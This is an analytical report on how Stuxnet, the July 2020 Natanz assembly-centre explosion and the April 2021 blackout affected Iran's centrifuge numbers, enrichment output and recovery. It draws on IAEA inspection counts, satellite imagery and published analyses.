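The two calculations disagree because each cascade was producing much more in 2010 than in 2009. Iran put about 34 kg of UF6 a month into the average cascade it was feeding from June to October 2009, and about 53 kg a month over the following year. The share that came out as LEU rose only slightly, from 9.1 to 9.8%, so most of the increase in output came from running more gas through each cascade.

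Output per centrifuge rose from 0.5 SWU a year in 2009 to 0.9 in 2010, most likely because many of the centrifuges in the cascades Iran was feeding in 2009 did not work. The machines themselves probably had not improved that much. At the 2010 rate, about 2,700 centrifuges could have matched the output of the 4,000 to 4,900 that Iran was feeding in the summer and autumn of 2009.

The amount of gas that Iran discarded also suggests trouble with the centrifuges. When centrifuges vibrate or break, the plant dumps their gas. In November 2009 inspectors found 2,026 kg of slightly enriched gas in the dump cylinder, almost a tenth of everything Iran had fed into the plant since 2007.

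Albright and colleagues suggest that the operators prioritized replacing broken centrifuges in the cascades that were enriching. They could have taken the replacements from idle cascades nearby. By early 2010 Iran could have had fewer cascades in use but more working centrifuges in them.

Operators may also have become better at running the plant. Albright and Walrond wrote in March 2010 that output per machine should improve with experience. In 2011 they suggested another explanation, that the cascades still running after the attack, mostly in A24, had always been the better ones. That would raise the average output per machine, but it can't explain why total output rose, because switching off poor cascades does not make the good ones produce more.

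If many of the machines being fed in 2009 were not working, the estimate of a three-month loss is too high, because it is calculated as if each cascade that Iran stopped feeding had been fully productive.

### Other causes of the trouble in A26

A batch of faulty parts could also explain the failures in A26, since the IR-1 is hard to make well. Albright and colleagues thought this was possible but fit the evidence poorly. It would be unusual for Iran to build its second module worse than its first, and faulty machines should have failed sooner, whereas A26 had been doing well until June 2009.

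The first objection could be answered if A24 contained foreign parts. Iran had acknowledged getting 500 centrifuges from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology abroad. The network would have had to supply up to 2,500 more to fill A24, and Albright and colleagues know of no evidence that it did.

The performance figures partly support the bad-parts explanation. Average output per machine fell from 0.7–0.8 SWU a year in mid-2008, when Iran had only begun using A26, to about 0.5 by early 2009, months before the speed payload existed. The valve payload already existed and could have contributed to the drop.

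Performance fell again once Iran brought the damaged cascades back. In early 2010 the plant used about 10 kg of gas to make 1 kg of LEU, the ratio Iran expected. Over the year to August 2011 it used 13 kg. Albright and Walrond say this was about as poor as in the summer of 2009, though the IAEA totals for June to October 2009 give about 11 kg. The two suggest that the cascades in A26 worked less well than those in A24.

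So A26 probably had a chronic problem that Stuxnet did not cause. But that would not explain why Iran had to disconnect centrifuges in 11 of 18 cascades in less than three months. The sudden loss fits a worm that attacked cascades in groups. The timing also fits, because in November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear agency, said that a virus had reached its nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", though he denied that it had done any harm.

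The Stuxnet explanation doesn't easily account for A24, which the worm should have damaged as well. Albright and colleagues say Iran may have replaced the broken machines in A24 before inspectors could see a gap, or A24 may have used different equipment. Stuxnet's speed payload attacked only if it found at least 33 frequency converters of two particular makes, and Iran had changed suppliers several times, buying from German and Turkish companies among others.

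The *New York Times* reported in January 2010 that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with power units that Iran bought in Turkey. Albright and colleagues think these were frequency converters used in the pilot plant. The reported damage was limited, but damage from similar tampering in the underground plant would look the same to an inspector as damage from a worm.

Iran could also have been moving centrifuges rather than losing them. Albright and Walrond raised this possibility in March 2010, when Iran was building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. Later reports make it unlikely. Inspectors visited Fordow regularly and had found no centrifuges there as of 19 February 2011. The pilot plant at Natanz added only one more cascade of 164 centrifuges in the spring of 2010, and the two cascades in A28 that Iran had emptied or begun to empty by then would have been enough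 to supply it.

Sanctions and the shortage of high-strength steel help explain why Iran was slow to add centrifuges after late 2009, though not why machines broke then. In October 2011, Albright and Walrond found that the number of installed IR-1s had levelled off at around 8,000, down from a peak of almost 9,000. They thought sanctions would also make it hard for Iran to build thousands of its advanced centrifuges.

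Stuxnet may also have caused delayed damage. Albright and Walrond suggest that the changes of speed could have shortened the life of machines that survived them, though many were also nearly five years old, and IR-1s don't last much longer than that. In the year to August 2011, Iran needed about 5,860 centrifuges to make 150 kg of LEU a month, whereas 4,820 would have been enough at the previous year's performance. If delayed wear caused the whole difference, it reduced output by about 30 kg a month. That is an upper limit and probably far too high, since the plant had performed about as badly in 2009.

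### Whether output would have grown faster without the worm

Jones concluded that Stuxnet had not slowed Iran at all. He was arguing against officials who said that Iran now needed three to five years to build a bomb, when earlier estimates had been a year or less. He is right that a 20% fall in the number of cascades can't make a programme take three to five times as long. His claim that no production was lost is weaker, because he compares 2010 with the poor performance of 2009 rather than with what Iran would have made in 2010 without the attack.

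In a February 2011 update, the Institute for Science and International Security found that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010, helped to slow the plant's expansion and used up part of a limited supply of spare centrifuges, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium (LEU), according to Dawn. Iran Times' *Stuxnet hit ‘significant’* reported that Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster in English, quoted the finding on LEU but left out the institute's view that the attack's effect was significant.

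Albright and colleagues had argued two months earlier that Iran may have missed its own targets, because even its higher output in 2010 was far below what the IR-1 was designed to achieve. The size of the shortfall depends on how many more cascades Iran would have fed without Stuxnet and how well they would have worked.

The 2011 figures give some idea of how well the missing cascades would have performed. Compared with 2010, Iran was feeding about 1,900 more centrifuges and making about 28 kg more LEU a month. That is about 14 kg a month for each 1,000 added machines, compared with about 31 kg per 1,000 for the machines in use in 2010. If the missing cascades would have done as poorly as the later additions, Iran lost less than half as much LEU as it would have if they had matched the cascades it kept running.

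The table uses these two rates as low and high estimates for late November 2009 through October 2010, when Iran made about 122 kg a month from an average of 24 cascades.

| Cascades Iran might have fed without the attack | LEU not made (kg) | Months of actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 30, as in May 2009 | 160–350 | 1–3 |
| 36, all of A24 and A26 | 320–690 | 3–6 |
| One more each month after May 2009, reaching 47 | 470–1,000 | 4–8 |

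The last row is hard to believe, even though one new cascade a month is roughly the pace at which Iran had brought A26 into use, and Iran had enough machines installed to keep going. Iran had left A28 idle since before the big losses, and officials close to the IAEA said in early 2010 that Iran did not seem focused on adding centrifuges. The first two rows are more plausible, but in both, the entire shortfall is still attributed to Stuxnet, including whatever was due to bad parts.

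Stuxnet's effect on the programme's milestones was smaller than the last column might suggest. Jones estimated that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb from 1,900 kg of 3.5% uranium (about 2,800 kg as UF6). Iran's total production reached that level in August 2010, roughly one to four months later than it would have in the three scenarios.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay reaches a similar conclusion in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), arguing that the worm caused a temporary slowdown at best. He uses the case to dispute the idea that cyberattacks let weak states threaten strong ones, since Stuxnet took great skill to build and its target recovered.

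Barzashka goes further, concluding that the worm was neither very effective nor well timed, and that it may have been a net benefit to Iran, partly because of how Iran responded. The rise in output per centrifuge would fit this, but Albright and Walrond expected output to improve with experience anyway, and the counts can't show whether the attack sped up that improvement. The counts suggest that the attack was badly timed if the aim was to cut production, because many of the centrifuges it broke were producing nothing.

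### What the attack cost each side

Rebecca Slayton, who studies the politics of security technology, compared the costs of attack and defence in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). She argues that the balance can be judged only between a particular attacker and defender, not for cyberspace as a whole. It depends on what each stands to gain, less what their operations cost them, and those costs depend mostly on the skills of the organisations involved.

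For Stuxnet, she concludes that the attackers very likely spent much more than Iran did. Causing precise physical effects through software is expensive because it requires detailed knowledge of the machinery as well as the code. But she estimates that each side saw the benefits as roughly a hundred times greater than the costs, so cost probably mattered little to either. The comparison involves guesswork because no government has published a budget for the operation.

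The monetary cost also understates what Iran lost. Its main losses were about 1,000 centrifuges, up to a week of production and the work of cleaning its control systems. But if Iran had materials for only 1,000 to 4,000 more IR-1s, as Albright and Stricker thought, replacing the broken centrifuges had used up between a fifth and a half of those it could otherwise still have added. Iran evidently found more material later, given how many IR-1s it had by 2013.

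## What satellite images show about the July 2020 explosion

Stuxnet broke centrifuges that Iran had already installed. The explosion of 2 July 2020 hit the building where Iran assembled new ones, so its effect barely shows in the inspectors' production figures. Most of the early evidence came from commercial satellite images.

### What the assembly centre did

Iran began building the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center, in the north-west corner of the Natanz site, in 2012. It kept the building shut after signing the 2015 nuclear deal and opened it in 2018, after the United States withdrew, according to Rouhi's *Explosion at Natanz* (2020).

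A workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, made rotor tubes for advanced centrifuges and the bellows that join them. Workers at the Natanz centre did the last stage of work, assembling these parts into complete rotors, balancing them and test-spinning them. The rotors then went to an enrichment plant, where each one fitted into an outer casing already standing in the cascade.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2021) estimates that the centre could produce a few to several thousand advanced centrifuges a year. By its figures, an IR-4 in a full cascade produces 3.3 SWU a year and an IR-6 about 5.25. At those rates, 3,000 new machines would add 10,000 to 16,000 SWU a year, compared with about 4,000 from the 5,060 IR-1s then running underground.

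The explosion did not reduce that 4,000. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy agency, said on state television that the enrichment site was working "as before" (Al Arabiya, *Explosion at Iran nuclear site hit new centrifuge plant*, 2020), and the growth of the stockpile that quarter supports his statement.

But the enrichment lost with an assembly hall grows quickly over time. Suppose the hall would have supplied 250 machines a month, each doing 4 SWU a year, and Iran would have installed them at once. The missing machines would have done about 1,500 SWU after six months and about 6,000 after a year, which is more than the underground plant produced in a year. Doubling the repair time quadruples the loss. These figures hold only if Iran would have used the hall at close to full capacity, which it had not yet done.

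### What the images showed

Iran at first described a limited fire in a "shed under construction". The same day, Fabian Hinz, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, identified the building as the assembly centre by matching satellite images to a state television programme about it.

Estimates of the damage rose as better images came in. A Planet Labs image from 3 July seemed to show damage to half the building, according to the Inquirer's *Iran confirms damaged nuclear site was centrifuge facility*. Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020), in *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, used sharper images from 4 and 5 July and called the damage to the main hall "likely irreparable". Their report of 8 July, which Iran International's *Natanz nuclear site explosion was much more severe than initially reported* quotes at length, found that the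 blast had destroyed nearly three-quarters of the main hall and that fire had blackened much of the rest. Iran would probably have to demolish the building and start again.

Albright, Burkhard and Pabian also thought they saw a crater at the north-west corner, which suggested a single large detonation and perhaps a bomb. A day later they withdrew part of this in *Update on Assessing the Detonation at the Natanz Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2020). The company Maxar had released an image taken on 8 July from a different angle, and pairing it with the earlier ones let them see the site in three dimensions. The crater now looked more like a pile of rubble. They placed the blast just inside the building, near a feature below ground level that might have been a gas pipe. If gas was involved, the cause could have been an accident, a planted device or a cyberattack that led to a leak.

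So the images could not establish that the explosion was sabotage. The case for a bomb rests on statements by a Middle Eastern intelligence officer and a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, reported in Fassihi, Pérez-Peña and Bergman's *Iran Admits Serious Damage to Natanz Nuclear Site, Setting Back Program* (2020). The estimate of the damage to the hall did not depend on the cause, and the revision did not change it.

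The analysts inferred the damage to the building's contents from the state of the roof and walls. They expected that most of the balancing machines, measuring equipment and test stands were beyond repair. Iran confirmed some of this on 5 July, when its spokesman said that precision measuring devices were among the equipment destroyed or damaged. The analysts also suggested that the blast may have destroyed a large storeroom of components and finished rotors. Nobody has confirmed that loss, which would matter a great deal because a few hundred finished rotors would have been enough for two cascades. IAEA inspectors probably knew much more about what was in the storeroom, since Iran was still declaring its rotors to the agency at the time.

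### Where the work went

Iran never repaired the building. In April 2021 Ali Akbar Salehi, who was again head of the nuclear agency, said on television that Iran had built a temporary hall to replace the lost one. According to an English summary of the interview, he said instead that Iran had restored the old hall, but an image from November 2021 showed it still in ruins.

The temporary hall was much harder to find in satellite images because Iran had put it in an existing building. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Video Walk-Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center*, relied mainly on a promotional video the agency had released. Half-basement windows in the video suggested that the hall was in the administration building at Natanz, where Iran used to assemble IR-1s. The video showed 20 rigs for straightening and balancing rotors and very few staff, though some workers may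 have avoided the camera. From this and the pace of installation, they estimated that the workshop could assemble between a few hundred and several hundred centrifuges a year, perhaps a tenth of what the destroyed centre could have assembled.

Iran planned to build the permanent replacement in tunnels under a mountain south of the underground plant. Kamalvandi had promised a larger building with the most modern equipment, and Salehi said that work was under way "24/7" to move all the sensitive halls into the mountain. Progress was slow. In mid-2022 some officials cited unexpected trouble with the excavation, and US officials did not expect the site to open that year or the next.

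On 23 June 2021, while Iran was relying on the temporary hall, a drone struck the Karaj workshop that made the rotor tubes and bellows. Iran blamed Israel. Diplomats told the *Wall Street Journal* that production resumed on a limited scale in August and then sped up, and that by mid-November the workshop had made parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges, about one cascade. Inspectors could not verify this because the attack had damaged their cameras and Iran did not let them install new ones until December.

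In January 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would move production of rotor tubes and bellows to a new site in Isfahan, which a European diplomat called "better protected", according to The National's *Iran stops using nuclear site after attack, says UN watchdog* (2022). Inspectors sealed the Karaj machines within days. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reported that Iran moved these machines to Natanz, where they stood idle under seal. They were due to start again on 13 April. The move thus put the machines out of use for nearly three months, longer than the drone strike seems to have stopped the workshop. Isfahan may have filled the gap, but the IAEA couldn't confirm that production there had begun.

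Satellite images were little help in locating the Isfahan workshop. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2022), in *Where are Iran's new centrifuge manufacturing capabilities?*, found no suitable new building at the city's main nuclear site. They saw that Iran had been reinforcing the entrances to an old tunnel complex there since around the end of 2020, and a former senior inspector told them that the workshops would fit inside. But Iran could just as well have used one of the many existing buildings, or an industrial site elsewhere near the city.

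Centrifuge production was still dispersed in June 2025, when Israel openly bombed Iran and the IAEA recorded hits on centrifuge workshops in Isfahan, Tehran and Karaj. That campaign was much more extensive than the sabotage. Five months later, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* found from satellite images that Iran did not appear able to make centrifuges in significant numbers.

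### How many advanced centrifuges Iran installed

If the loss of the assembly centre held Iran back, Iran should have installed fewer advanced centrifuges afterwards than it otherwise would have. The table gives the number of advanced cascades, each with 174 machines, in the underground plant at Natanz. Iran Watch notes that the first appeared in an IAEA report in November 2020. The December figure is from an IAEA update, and the April ones are from Murphy (2021), a Reuters correspondent. The last two rows are from the September and November editions of *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021).

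| Date | IR-2m cascades | IR-4 cascades |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2020 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 April 2021 (in use) | 4 | 1 |
| 21 April 2021 (installed) | 6 | 2 |
| 25 August 2021 (installed) | 6 | 2 |
| 12 November 2021 (installed) | 6 | 2 |

Iran went from no advanced cascades to eight within ten months of the explosion, then added none for the rest of the period. The April blackout damaged some of these cascades, but the number installed did not change. Iran had told the IAEA that it would install four more cascades of IR-4s and one of IR-6s, but by November it had not started on any.

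The rapid start is weak evidence of recovery, because most of the machines were IR-2m centrifuges. Iran had installed six cascades of these, about 1,000 machines, in the same plant in 2013, and had removed them under the 2015 deal. In April 2021 it again had six cascades, with up to 1,044 machines. Most of these probably came out of storage, so Iran would not have needed the assembly centre to make them.

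The IR-4 and IR-6 are a better test. In June 2020 the main IR-6 cascade at the Natanz pilot plant had 135 machines. By November 2021 it had up to 164, and there were another 189 IR-6s at Fordow, according to Albright and colleagues. Including the two underground IR-4 cascades, Iran had about 570 more machines than it had a little over 16 months earlier, an increase of roughly 400 a year. At 3,000 a year, the destroyed centre would have assembled about 4,000 in that time.

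Iran probably would not have installed anything close to 4,000, though. The year-to-year installation ratios in *Updated Highlights of Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges for December 2022* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2022) imply that Iran installed only about 600 advanced centrifuges of all types in the two years to November 2020, although the centre was open for most of that time. This was partly because of the nuclear deal's limits, which Iran only began to break in 2019. Some machines may also have gone into storage. In the year after November 2020, Iran installed up to 1,600, so the pace rose after the explosion, though much of the increase may have come from storage.

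Iran's own targets give a more realistic idea of what it lost. A law passed in December 2020 called for 1,000 IR-6s within about a year. Iran had around 400 in November 2021, including small test groups, and 545 in late May 2022. In November 2021, the missing 600 would have added about 3,200 SWU a year and the four missing IR-4 cascades about 2,300, which together equal about 44% of the 12,400 SWU a year that Iran was then operating.

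Not all of that shortfall was due to the explosion. Albright and Burkhard tie the delays to the loss of the assembly centre, but they also report that the IR-6 may still have been in development. Iran had trouble making the carbon-fibre bellows for it, and in January 2021 began producing metal ones for testing. The drone strike on Karaj also cut the supply of parts for about two months in the summer of 2021, and parliament may have set a target that Iran could not have met anyway.

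In the autumn of 2022 Iran installed 1,740 advanced centrifuges in about two months, including 1,566 IR-2ms. The temporary workshop could not have assembled so many in that time. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso offer two explanations. Iran may have been producing many more centrifuges since 2018 than anyone knew, or it may have taken them from a hidden stock made before the 2015 deal took effect. Analysts had long suspected that Iran made 3,000 IR-2ms before the deal but installed only about 1,000.

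If the hidden stock existed, Iran had roughly 2,000 spare machines while it seemed to be short of them. It could have installed them much earlier, so the 2021 counts would reflect Iran's choices as well as its supply. Iran Watch suggests that Iran may have timed some installations to gain leverage in negotiations. But the stock would not have helped with the IR-4 or IR-6. Iran added no IR-4 cascade underground between April 2021 and the autumn of 2022, which is good evidence that it really was short of IR-4s.

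### Whether Iran had recovered by spring 2021

Observers disagreed about this at the time. In March 2021, after the IAEA reported that Iran had begun feeding its first underground IR-4 cascade, the *Jerusalem Post* article *Iran has not yet recovered from Natanz explosion* cited unnamed sources who said that Iran was far from a full recovery. The article also reported that defence officials had indicated the programme was less advanced than in July 2020. Albright told the newspaper that the IR-4s came from existing stock or very limited new production, and that Iran still could not mass-produce advanced centrifuges.

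In a June analysis for the Washington Institute, *Iran Nuclear Watchdog Report Suggests Impact of Suspected Israeli Sabotage*, Henderson (2021) instead wrote that the explosion had set back centrifuge assembly by many months, but that Iran "may have just fully recovered" when the blackout struck in April. He didn't say what this was based on.

Measured by the number of machines installed, Henderson is right and even understates his case. Iran had no advanced cascades underground before the explosion and was using five there on 1 April 2021. By the same measure, the officials were wrong to claim that Iran was behind its position of July 2020. The officials also had a reason to stress the damage, since the newspaper had reported earlier that Israel meant the attack as a public warning.

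The officials were right if the measure is Iran's capacity to assemble more centrifuges. The temporary hall opened only in April and was several times smaller than the one it replaced. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, thought Iran probably still had key assembly equipment, because it had not put "all eggs in one basket" in the past. He was right that Iran could carry on, as the two IR-4 cascades show, but what it had elsewhere did not amount to a second assembly centre. In July 2020, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Iran Suffer a Nuclear Setback?* had likewise described Natanz as the main site for mass production, though not the only place that made advanced centrifuges.

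The replacement facility under the mountain was still unfinished in November 2022, 28 months after the explosion. Unless Iran had a large assembly line that outsiders hadn't found, it needed longer than that to restore large-scale assembly.

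## What inspectors' counts show about the April 2021 blackout

On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the main and emergency power to the underground plant at Natanz and damaged centrifuges that were enriching uranium. IAEA inspectors counted the working cascades eight days before the blackout and three more times by mid-November, so its effect on enrichment is much easier to follow than that of the July 2020 blast, which wrecked a hall for assembling new centrifuges.

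### Why a power cut breaks centrifuges

The explosion at Natanz knocked out both the outside power supply and the backup meant to keep the centrifuges spinning if that supply failed. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* cites an intelligence source who told the *New York Times* that someone had smuggled in a bomb and set it off remotely. Fereydoun Abbasi, then head of the Iranian parliament's energy committee, said the plotters had meant to damage the emergency cable as well as the central supply.

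Electricity comes back fairly quickly. Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said the day after the blackout that parts of the plant were running on emergency power. Heinonen, the former IAEA official, thought Iran would need a few weeks to replace a custom-built transformer. Albright told Zero Day that the real aim was probably to destroy centrifuges.

Operators have to slow an IR-1 from full speed in steps, pausing at each one while the rotor settles. Without power they can't do this, and the rotor coasts down through the speeds at which it vibrates strongly. The casing is only a few millimetres away, so a vibrating rotor can scrape against it and break apart. The gas inside can also turn solid. Stuxnet's slow phase exploited the same vibration problem.

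If metal dust and fragments from a broken rotor get into the cascade's pipes, they can break the next machines too. Heinonen said the narrow pipes are very hard to clean, so technicians have to replace them, which takes a lot of time. He expected this work to delay Iran more than the electrical repairs.

An orderly stop does much less harm, to judge by the halt of November 2010, after which Iran was feeding all but one of its cascades again within about a week. (It may have kept the machines spinning without gas.)

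### How many centrifuges broke

Iranian officials gave very different numbers for the centrifuges damaged. Abbas Araghchi, the deputy foreign minister, said that 60 centrifuges "may have been damaged", according to Nuclear Engineering International. A month later Iran Times (2021) reported that Alireza Zakani, the head of the parliament's research centre, had said on television that "several thousand" were damaged or destroyed. The first figure may have been a guess, because damage to a centrifuge is mostly internal and technicians have to open the casing to see it.

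The inspectors' counts are much closer to Zakani's figure. The table shows how many underground cascades Iran was feeding on four dates. The counts come from IAEA reports and, for November, from Albright and colleagues. The last column is a rough estimate of capacity, assuming 0.9 SWU a year for each IR-1, 4 for each IR-2m and 3.3 for each IR-4.

| Date in 2021 | IR-1 | IR-2m | IR-4 | Total fed | SWU a year |
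|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 30 | 4 | 1 | 35 | 7,900 |
| 24 May | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 5,500 |
| 25 August | 29 | 5 | 2 | 36 | 9,000 |
| 13 November | 28 | 6 | 2 | 36 | 9,600 |

Iran may have been feeding slightly more cascades just before the blackout than on 3 April. Murphy (2021) quotes a senior diplomat who put the number at 35 to 37, which would mean Iran was feeding 43 to 46% fewer cascades six weeks after the attack.

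In their June analysis, Albright and colleagues concluded that the attack had apparently destroyed 15 IR-1 cascades and three IR-2m cascades, half of those installed. Those cascades would have held about 2,500 IR-1 and 500 IR-2m centrifuges. Ordinary breakage, at the 7 or 8% a year recorded before the blackout, would have destroyed only about 45 IR-1s in six weeks.

The figure for the IR-1s is plausible, although some machines in the idle cascades probably survived. The figure for the IR-2ms is weaker. Iran was feeding four IR-2m cascades on 3 April and three on 24 May. It had installed two more by 21 April, but may not have started them by 24 May. Salehi said the attack had damaged only IR-1s, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of one IR-2m cascade and much harder with the loss of three.

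If the blackout broke most of the machines in 15 IR-1 cascades, it destroyed more than twice as many centrifuges in one day as Stuxnet probably did over several months.

### The fall in output

Most early reports judged the damage by the growth of Iran's stock of enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's May report, the stock grew by 273 kg between mid-February and 22 May. A press report reposted by Energy Bulletin put the previous quarter's growth at 525 kg. (Masses from here on are of uranium alone, unless marked as UF6.) Henderson took the slowdown as a sign that Iran was running fewer centrifuges.

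But the quarter includes 54 days before the blackout and only about 40 after it. If Iran had kept up the previous quarter's pace of roughly 5 kg a day until the blackout on 11 April, it would have added the whole 273 kg by then and nothing afterwards.

That overstates the fall a little, because the stock depends on more than the underground plant's output. Iran had been enriching some of its LEU to 20% since January and began enriching some to 60% in April. The IAEA also left about 30 kg of the pilot plant's waste out of the total.

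The plant's production is a better guide. Iran said it made 335.7 kg of UF6 underground from mid-February to 21 May, which contains 227 kg of uranium. The IAEA did not give separate figures for before and after the blackout, but the autumn's output allows a rough split. From late August to early November, the plant made 4.9 kg a day from natural uranium, with a capacity of about 9,300 SWU a year. Iran was still adding cascades before the blackout, and the plant's capacity from mid-February until then averaged about 6,800 SWU a year. At the autumn's ratio of output to capacity, it would have made about 190 kg in those 54 days.

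That leaves about 35 kg for the 40 days after the blackout, or less than 1 kg a day. Without the attack, the plant could have made about 4 kg a day, so output fell by around 80%. Because the 35 kg is a small difference between two larger numbers, a 10% error in the estimate for the first 54 days could put the fall as low as about 65% or as high as about 90%. Albright and colleagues said only that output had fallen by more than half.

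The 20 cascades that inspectors saw on 24 May could have made 35 kg in about 12 days. So Iran probably fed few or no underground cascades for several weeks, and restarted most of the 20 only shortly before the count. Soon after the explosion, Salehi claimed that enrichment at Natanz "has not stopped", but that may have been true only of the pilot plant.

### Recovery by November

By 25 August, four and a half months after the blackout, Iran was feeding 36 cascades underground, one more than on 3 April. If capacity grew steadily over the summer, it passed its 3 April level in late July. Restoring capacity therefore took between three and a half and four and a half months.

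Capacity ended up above its old level because of advanced cascades that Iran was adding anyway. Before the blackout, Iran had told the IAEA that it would install six cascades of IR-2ms and two of IR-4s, and three of these eight were not yet in use on 3 April. The IR-1s had not fully recovered even by November, when Iran was feeding 28 of the 31 installed IR-1 cascades. Albright and colleagues call the recovery almost complete, which is fair, since two or three cascades out of 31 could be idle for ordinary reasons.

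Their own totals, which also cover the pilot plant and the second enrichment plant at Fordow, rise from 9,300 SWU a year in May to 11,700 in August and 12,400 in November. The August and November totals agree with the table once those plants are added. The May total is about 1,000 SWU a year higher than the table's rates would give, so capacity may have fallen less than the table suggests.

Output seemed to recover even faster, but Iran was drawing on its stockpile of enriched uranium. The underground plant made 505 kg of LEU between 22 May and 27 August, or 5.3 kg a day. In June and July it alternated between natural uranium and uranium already enriched to up to 2%, and it produced faster on the enriched feed, according to the IAEA's September report. Starting at 2% saves much of the enrichment work. With natural uranium alone, the plant would have made roughly 370 kg.

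Iran's total stock meanwhile shrank by 800 kg, because Iran was turning a large amount of 2% uranium into a smaller amount of 5%. The stock's growth is therefore a misleading measure of the plant's performance, since it makes the summer, when the plant was recovering, look far worse than the spring, when it was attacked.

Output lost is best measured by the plant's capacity to do separative work, which leaves the enriched feed out of account. There are two reasonable baselines:

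- If Iran had stayed at its capacity of 3 April, the plant lost about 135 kg in the first 40 days and about 40 kg more by late July. That is about six weeks of normal output.
- If Iran had been running all eight advanced cascades and all 30 IR-1 cascades from 21 April, it lost about 320 kg by mid-November, or two months of output at that higher rate.

The second figure is closer to the delay the blackout caused, since Iran had installed all eight advanced cascades by that date and went on to use them. Two months is probably a little high, though, because it would be right only if Iran would otherwise have started the advanced cascades at once and kept every IR-1 cascade running.

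The repairs may also have delayed other plans by keeping technicians busy replacing broken machines. Iran wrote to the IAEA on 9 April, two days before the blackout, that it would add six more IR-1 cascades with 1,024 machines. The letter arrived on 12 April, so it looked like a response to the attack. Iran had not begun installing any of these cascades by late August and had installed one by November. The other five would have added less than 800 SWU a year, or about 8% of the plant's capacity. However, Iran was slow to install other planned cascades as well, so the repairs may not explain the delay.

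### The stock of spare centrifuges

Iran could replace so many IR-1s because it had thousands of them in storage. The 2015 deal had left about 12,000 there, not counting the machines Iran could keep installed at Natanz and the 1,044 it could keep at Fordow. Five years of ordinary replacements would have used up perhaps 1,000 to 2,000, so Iran probably had 10,000 to 11,000 spares at the time of the blackout. Replacing every machine in 15 cascades would have taken about a quarter of them.

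The stored machines had been out of use for years, so it was uncertain whether they would work. The return of 14 IR-1 cascades between 24 May and 25 August suggests that most did. Albright and colleagues inferred that Iran had enough IR-1s and IR-2ms to replace at least half of those installed on the day of the explosion. But inspectors did not see the machines leave storage, and Iran may have repaired some cascades or restarted them after cleaning.

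Heinonen had thought it would be quicker to abandon the damaged cascades and build new ones in an empty part of the hall. He said 1,500 IR-2ms would restore Iran's old capacity, and the work would take about six months if Iran had everything it needed. His estimate covered replacing all the IR-1s. An IR-2m has four times the output of an IR-1, so about 630 of them would have been enough to make up for 15 cascades.

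On 12 April Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif promised to replace all the damaged centrifuges with more advanced ones, and a day later Araghchi announced 1,000 additional machines, according to The Iran Primer. Iran did install more advanced cascades that month, but it had planned them before the attack. By November it was running nearly all its IR-1 cascades again but had still not begun the IR-6 cascade planned for the underground plant.

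So Iran made most of the repairs with old spares, which it had because of the 2015 deal's limits. If the deal had required Iran to destroy its surplus IR-1s, it would have had to make about 2,500 new ones or get the same capacity from advanced machines, at a time when it could assemble only a few hundred a year. The IR-2ms from before the deal would have helped, but recovery would probably have taken much longer.

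### Enrichment to 60%

Iran also began enriching uranium to a higher level. On 13 April it told the IAEA that it would produce 60% enriched uranium, having never gone above 20%, and President Hassan Rouhani called this a direct response to the attack. On 17 April, six days after the blackout, the IAEA verified that production had begun in the pilot plant. Iran declared that the first product was 55.3% U-235, and a sample taken on 22 April contained up to 63%.

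This was possible because a country's total capacity has very little effect on the level of enrichment it can reach. Most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium goes into the first steps, when U-235 is rare and operators must process a large mass of gas. By the SWU formula, with 0.3% U-235 left in the waste, getting from natural uranium to 5% takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. Reaching 20% takes almost nine tenths, and reaching 60% takes about 97%.

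A small plant can therefore make 60% uranium if it has enough 5% uranium to feed it. In May the pilot plant was using one cascade of 164 IR-6s to make 60% uranium and two others to re-enrich the waste. Even in November, when it was using two cascades of IR-4s and IR-6s for 60% production, Albright and colleagues estimated the cascades' capacity at 1,477 SWU a year, about 12% of Iran's total. Iran had 1,773 kg of 5% uranium in May and almost exactly as much at the end of August.

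Production of 20% enriched uranium did not slow either. Iran made it at Fordow, which the blackout did not affect, at 0.44 kg a day in both the quarter of the attack and the next.

Iran had no 60% uranium on the day of the blackout. Its stock was 2.4 kg in May, 10 kg at the end of August and 17.7 kg in early November. Albright and colleagues estimate that a bomb made directly from 60% uranium would need about 40 kg.

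### Breakout time

*Iran's Newest Nuclear Steps Won't Make Up for Delays Caused by Explosion*, a memo by Misztal and Ruhe (2021) of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA) published within days of the attack, estimated that the blackout had added almost two months to breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. They estimated that Iran would have needed about one month once it finished an expansion announced on 10 April, and that it needed about three months after the explosion.

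For their estimate, Misztal and Ruhe assumed that the blackout had disabled all 5,060 underground IR-1s but none of the advanced centrifuges. Six weeks later, inspectors found half of the IR-1 cascades running. The assumption may have been roughly right for the first few weeks, when much of the plant was probably idle. Misztal and Ruhe also assumed that a bomb takes about 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium, that Iran had about 55 kg of 20% uranium, and that it could keep enriching at Fordow.

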